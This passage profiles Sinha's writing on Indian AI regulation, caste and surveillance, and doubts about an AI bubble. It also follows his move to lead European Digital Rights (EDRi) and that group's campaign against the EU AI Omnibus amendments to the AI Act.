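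In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) called the advisory ill-conceived and poorly drafted. His main objection was that an advisory can only explain existing law, and this one named no law that let the government demand prior approval. Chandrasekhar had said on Twitter that permission would protect companies from liability and that start-ups were exempt. Sinha asked what power the government had to offer such protection, and why start-ups should go without it if it was worth having. He also noted that no law defined "unreliable" or "undertested" AI, so companies could not know whether they were complying.

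CeRAI's *Beyond the AI Advisory* also found no clear legal backing for the advisory, and pointed out that the government called it non-binding while demanding immediate compliance. By early May, the government had replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement and relied more on self-regulation, according to ISAS's *India's Nimble AI Approach*. Many people had complained, including start-ups, so not much of the change can be credited to Sinha's article.

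He also disliked the lighter approach in the 66 pages of AI governance guidelines that the ministry published in November 2025. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) complained that the guidelines left most risks to existing laws without saying how enforcement would improve. Only deepfakes, which are politically sensitive, were addressed specifically, while facial recognition in public services got "a wide berth". The guidelines also recommended integrating AI with Aadhaar. Sinha was surprisingly mild about this, given his history with Aadhaar, and mostly treated it as a way for India to use its reputation for digital infrastructure.

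Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, was kinder to the earlier January draft, finding many laudable suggestions in it and thinking that some might lead to tighter regulation than people expected. Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change were closer to Sinha when they criticised India's "light touch" approach in a 2026 interview with Saumya Kalia.

The government has since changed its position. In December 2025 it told parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. By July 2026 the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said the time had probably come for one, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, as reported in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations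 next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law, but EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain the change.

Sinha's complaint about accountability still applies. The consultation paper is late, which the ministry attributes to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). India therefore has no general AI law as of 6 December 2026. It has stricter rules on deepfakes, which since February have given platforms three hours to remove synthetic content flagged by a court or competent authority. A new group coordinates AI policy across ministries, but IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* observed that it excludes the central bank, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board.

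### Caste, surveillance and Europe

Sinha also wrote about the people harmed by state technology. In 2024, Tech Policy Press published his survey of facial recognition in India. In his chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance*, he links caste with surveillance and argues that digital governance has, in the words of the subtitle, "legitimised caste discrimination".

Research supports that concern. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) found that Indian datasets often misrepresent the population, and that models best fit people with rich digital records, typically middle-class men. They named caste among the groups at issue. Sinha had seen a cruder version of the problem in 2017, when one of the welfare portals he examined was publishing people's caste alongside their mobile numbers.

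He has treated India as an example to learn from as well as a warning. EDRi credits him with a paper on what the EU could learn from Indian innovations in data governance. In April 2025 he wrote about technology policy as a tool of geopolitics. When EDRi announced his appointment the next month, it said the EU's geopolitical ambitions were increasingly driving Europe's digital agenda.

### The technical case for an AI bubble

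On 24 November 2025, shortly before he started at EDRi, Sinha took on the AI boom itself. Nvidia had just become the first listed company worth $5 trillion. Sinha (2025), in *Examining the Technical Critique That May Pop the AI Bubble*, thought it unlikely that paying customers could cover the industry's costs on its current path. Investors were really betting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), he argued, so it mattered whether current methods could produce it. He relayed four technical reasons for doubt:

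- Neural networks learn associations from examples. Their lack of understanding may be built into the way they learn, in which case more data and computing power will not fix it.
- Language models probably have no "world model", meaning an internal picture of how things work that supports predictions. A 2023 study had found signs of one in a model trained on the board game Othello, but later researchers concluded that the model used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb.
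- Reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, do very badly on complex problems, according to researchers at Apple.
- Small changes, such as irrelevant text or different lighting, can still fool AI systems.

The claim about complex problems already looked weak when Sinha repeated it. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. The problems were new that year, so shortcuts learned from the training data can't easily explain the result. Models have improved a good deal since.

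None of this settles what happens inside the models, and the argument over Othello could continue. But Sinha used that argument to suggest a limit on what AI could do, and the limit did not hold in at least one area, competition mathematics. He had relied heavily on well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, the interviewer Jon Bateman distinguishes critics who think the technology is a dead end from those who think the economics don't work. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) makes the economic case by comparing AI companies to Uber, which lost $33 billion over its first fourteen years while its investors hoped for a huge stock market flotation. Sinha linked the two critiques and ended by guessing that companies would not be promising AGI if their existing products could justify the investment.

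Customers have turned out to want the existing products, and the leading AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Sinha probably underestimated that demand, but his doubt about whether revenue would cover costs remains reasonable. American Affairs published the same complaint in February 2026, that money was going to companies that could not show how they would generate positive cash flow.

He may have overstated how much the American economy depended on AI. He cited the economist Jason Furman's figure that data centres accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure does not show how much the economy would have grown without the data-centre boom, because some of the money would have gone into other things and much of the hardware is imported.

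Share prices are a poor test of the technical argument, since they can fall because of debt or running costs while the models keep improving. Sinha, for example, attributed the sharp drop in Asian and European stock markets in early November 2025 to financial firms' warnings about inflated valuations, not to doubts about neural networks.

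## Executive Director of European Digital Rights

Sinha started at EDRi in December 2025. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 full members of the network, including Germany's Chaos Computer Club, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International, plus 12 affiliates and nine observers. An annual General Assembly adopts the network's strategy, elects its board and appoints the Executive Director.

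In April 2026 the Brussels office had 20 staff, including Sinha. EDRi's *Our Team* page lists him as Executive Director, and there is no sign that he has left since. According to the page, he leads fundraising and strategy, oversees staff management and represents EDRi in public. Ella Jakubowska heads the policy team, where Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun covers AI, and member organisations write much of the analysis of AI laws. Sinha is therefore responsible for EDRi's positions on AI but may not have drafted them.

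### The appointment

EDRi announced on 19 May 2025 that Sinha would succeed Claire Fernandez, who had led the organisation for seven years. Fernandez left in June, as planned. Sinha was not due to start until the last quarter of the year, so three managers ran EDRi in the meantime: Jakubowska, Andreea Belu from communications and Vanessa Buvens from membership. The senior finance officer and two board members helped them.

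EDRi gave mostly political reasons for choosing him. It said he recognised Europe's role in the world and the need for a "justice lens" in its strategy, and that he would connect its work to "larger fights". It also praised his fundraising and inclusive management style. EDRi mentioned no previous job in EU politics when it announced his appointment. It presumably wanted an outsider's view, since its policy team already knew Brussels well.

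In a statement published with the announcement, Sinha said he looked forward to bringing "a global perspective" to European debates and was especially committed to strengthening the network at a time when people were suffering from "digital authoritarianism, surveillance and control".

### The strategy and campaign he inherited

EDRi's members had adopted a new five-year strategy in Paris in May 2025. Fernandez (2025), in *The EDRi network adopts its 2025-2030 Strategy*, described a year of preparation that included 45 interviews and four rounds of feedback from members. The strategy has five objectives:

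- Resist surveillance, and promote an idea of safety that protects rights.
- Strengthen democratic accountability, free expression and participation.
- Counter the dominance of the largest technology companies and promote alternatives in the public interest.
- Build a resilient network.
- Contribute to wider social change, in Europe and beyond.

Sinha later wrote that this was EDRi's first strategy to adopt an explicit "cross-cutting decolonial lens". EDRi's *Network Strategy 2025 → 2030* (2025) is worded more modestly. It includes decolonial principles "among the multiple perspectives" that EDRi uses to understand threats to digital rights, but does not define them. Fernandez came closer to explaining what they mean in practice when she wrote that EDRi would remain European but support movements elsewhere and learn from them. EDRi's objection to a gap in the AI Act fits this aim, because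 the gap lets European companies export AI systems that they are banned from selling in the EU.

He also inherited a campaign against deregulation. The European Commission had made "simplification" a priority and was using "omnibus" proposals, which amend several laws at once. In October 2025 EDRi hosted a two-day summit for more than 100 opponents of deregulation. After a draft of the Digital Omnibus leaked, EDRi got over 130 organisations to urge the Commission not to reopen the main digital laws. The Commission published the package on 19 November with what EDRi considered minor improvements, and EDRi and its partners put up billboards across Brussels the same day.

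EDRi (2026) published its annual report on 29 June, with an introduction signed by Sinha. He writes that the EU has entered "an era of deregulation" in which hard-won protections "are being diluted", and that he took over at a time of "extreme volatility". He also describes unprecedented outside threats to groups that defend digital rights. EDRi's response included small grants to 16 members in 2025, and Sinha says it is now assessing them to design broader support. Almost everything he reports happened before he arrived, so the report is better evidence of his priorities than of his results.

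### What the AI Omnibus changes

The Digital Omnibus has two main parts. One concerns data protection and related laws, and the other, the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages. The heaviest obligations apply to high-risk systems, which include stand-alone software for decisions about jobs, education, credit or policing (listed in Annex III) and AI built into products such as toys and medical devices (covered by Annex I).

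EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with eight other organisations, goes through the final text. These are the main changes it describes:

| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties begin on 2 August 2026 | Duties begin on 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in high-risk fields that the provider considers not high-risk | Provider registers them in a public EU database and gives its reasons | Provider still registers them, but no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells them |
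| High-risk AI in machinery | The AI Act's own rules apply | Machinery law applies, and the Commission can add AI requirements to it |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Simpler paperwork | For small and medium-sized companies | Also for companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover under €150 million |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Can request documents directly | Go through market surveillance authorities, unless another law gives them direct access |

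The first delay is 16 months, although EDRi's analysis counts 15. For AI in products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The delay postpones Articles 13 and 14, the rules on interpretable output and human oversight that Sinha used in 2024 to argue that companies should give reasons. A bank's loan-scoring software may never have to comply with them if it is on the market before December 2027 and nobody substantially modifies it afterwards. EDRi warned that this rewards companies for launching early. Older systems used by public authorities, such as software for screening welfare claims, have until August 2030 to comply.

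Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. Hiring is a high-risk field, but Article 6(3) lets the company decide that its own product is not high-risk and so avoid most of the duties. Article 49(2) required it to register that decision publicly. The Commission wanted to delete this requirement, which would have left only internal documents that a regulator could request if it knew the product existed. Under the final text, the product still appears in the database, but its entry no longer shows why the company exempted it.

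EDRi also objected to a new rule that lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. It feared that using such data would become routine in AI development, and noted that AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised records. But without data on ethnicity, it is hard to tell whether lending software refuses one ethnic group more often than another. EDRi accepts that detecting bias matters, and the rule limits reuse of the data and requires its deletion. The objection is more convincing for systems outside the high-risk category, where the Act gives regulators few other ways to check what happens to the data.

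### The case for simplification

The Commission acted partly because of delays in designating national authorities and publishing the technical standards for high-risk systems, which Niestadt (2026) noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. The package also responded to a 2024 report on competitiveness that found EU digital rules too fragmented, complex and burdensome, according to PwC's *EU's Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* (2026).

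Supporters also argued that a delay would not change the rules. The law firm Kennedys made this point in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* (2026), noting that the proposed timetable did not alter Articles 9 to 15, which set out the main high-risk duties. But a system that reaches the market before the new deadline and never changes much can avoid those duties entirely.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but they do not explain why the Commission wanted to end registration. By the Commission's own estimate, ending registration would have saved a company about €100.

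### EDRi's objections and the final law

EDRi first concentrated on the registration duty in Article 49(2). On 11 February 2026, EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) announced a letter from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals who wanted to keep it. EDRi itself preferred that the whole proposal be rejected, but asked for the registration duty and several other safeguards if it was not.

By April, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had both restored registration in their negotiating positions, though with less information in each entry. The February letter may have helped, but many groups were lobbying for the same thing, and the tiny saving made the Commission's position hard to defend.

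EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 15 April with 41 signatories, asked the EU institutions to reject the proposal entirely. The full text, in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* (2026), criticises the Commission for producing no impact assessment and not consulting the public adequately. The signatories also opposed Parliament's plans for Annex I, which they thought would weaken protection in areas such as medical AI.

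The deal of 7 May met some of these objections. It kept registration and the duty on some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and it left Annex I in place except for machinery. EDRi blamed the machinery change, which went beyond the Commission's original proposal, on pressure from industry and the German government. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an EDRi member, said in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that "luckily" negotiators had rejected some of the most dangerous changes, but it still called the deal a rollback.

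EDRi was more critical. In June, its *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) urged Parliament and the Council to vote the agreement down, mainly because of the precedent it would set. If legislators reopen a law before it applies, companies can treat the waiting period as a second chance to weaken it. The machinery exemption supports that concern, since it had little to do with late standards.

But rejecting the deal in June would also have created a problem, because the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August. EDRi argued that the Commission should have provided guidance, compliance tools and properly funded authorities instead of a delay. This is a fair criticism of the previous two years, but the Commission could hardly have provided these things in a few weeks.

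EDRi also tried to offer a positive programme. On 23 June it held a summit in Brussels with 12 other organisations, where they launched a set of demands called "Make It Real". The organisers also invited someone from the other side, the Commission's team leader for regulatory simplification, who is included in the line-up in EDRi's *Fight for Us, Not for Them* (2026).

Parliament and the Council approved the deal anyway. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, 2026), the same day EDRi released the annual report with Sinha's warning about deregulation. The law entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems.

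The new law adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. EDRi called these harms "real and severe" but thought legislators had rushed the bans. It feared that loose wording on intimate images could lead companies to block lawful material, including consensual adult content and information on sexual health. Other parts of the AI Act kept to their timetable. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the transparency duties in Article 50, such as marking AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August.

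### Sinha's own writing in 2026

Sinha appears to have published little under his own name about the details of the AI Omnibus. His opening words in the annual report criticise deregulation in general. According to a brief summary on Feedbagel's news aggregator page *Digital rights and wrongs*, he calls the Digital Omnibus agenda a dangerous retreat from rights-based regulation in a Tech Policy Press article. That view is close to EDRi's position.

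Sinha (2026) wrote *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* during the international AI summit in India that February. He thought France and India had turned the summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, into a trade event. The Indian summit was a success as a trade event, with more than $200 billion of further investment expected over two years. But he argued that its promise to "democratise" AI meant little more than giving domestic companies better access to data and infrastructure. It did much less about the imbalance of power between companies and consumers, or between the state and its citizens.

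Sinha had hoped the summits would become like the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate commitments and build on them each time. He wanted India to bring together middle powers that depend on American and Chinese technology, so they could pool resources and share markets. But he also says India has often dropped its digital sovereignty policies under pressure from lobbyists and the United States, which would make it an unlikely leader for this.

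The article is also more critical of Aadhaar than his piece on India's AI guidelines three months earlier. He complained that India, in seeking a "third way" in digital policy different from that of richer countries, kept returning to public digital infrastructure with Aadhaar at its core. Officials expected these systems to enable surveillance and somehow also protect privacy. He still thought India needed its own approach, because rules from richer countries rarely work well where the state has less capacity to enforce them. He evidently does not see the EU laws that EDRi defends as a ready-made model for India.
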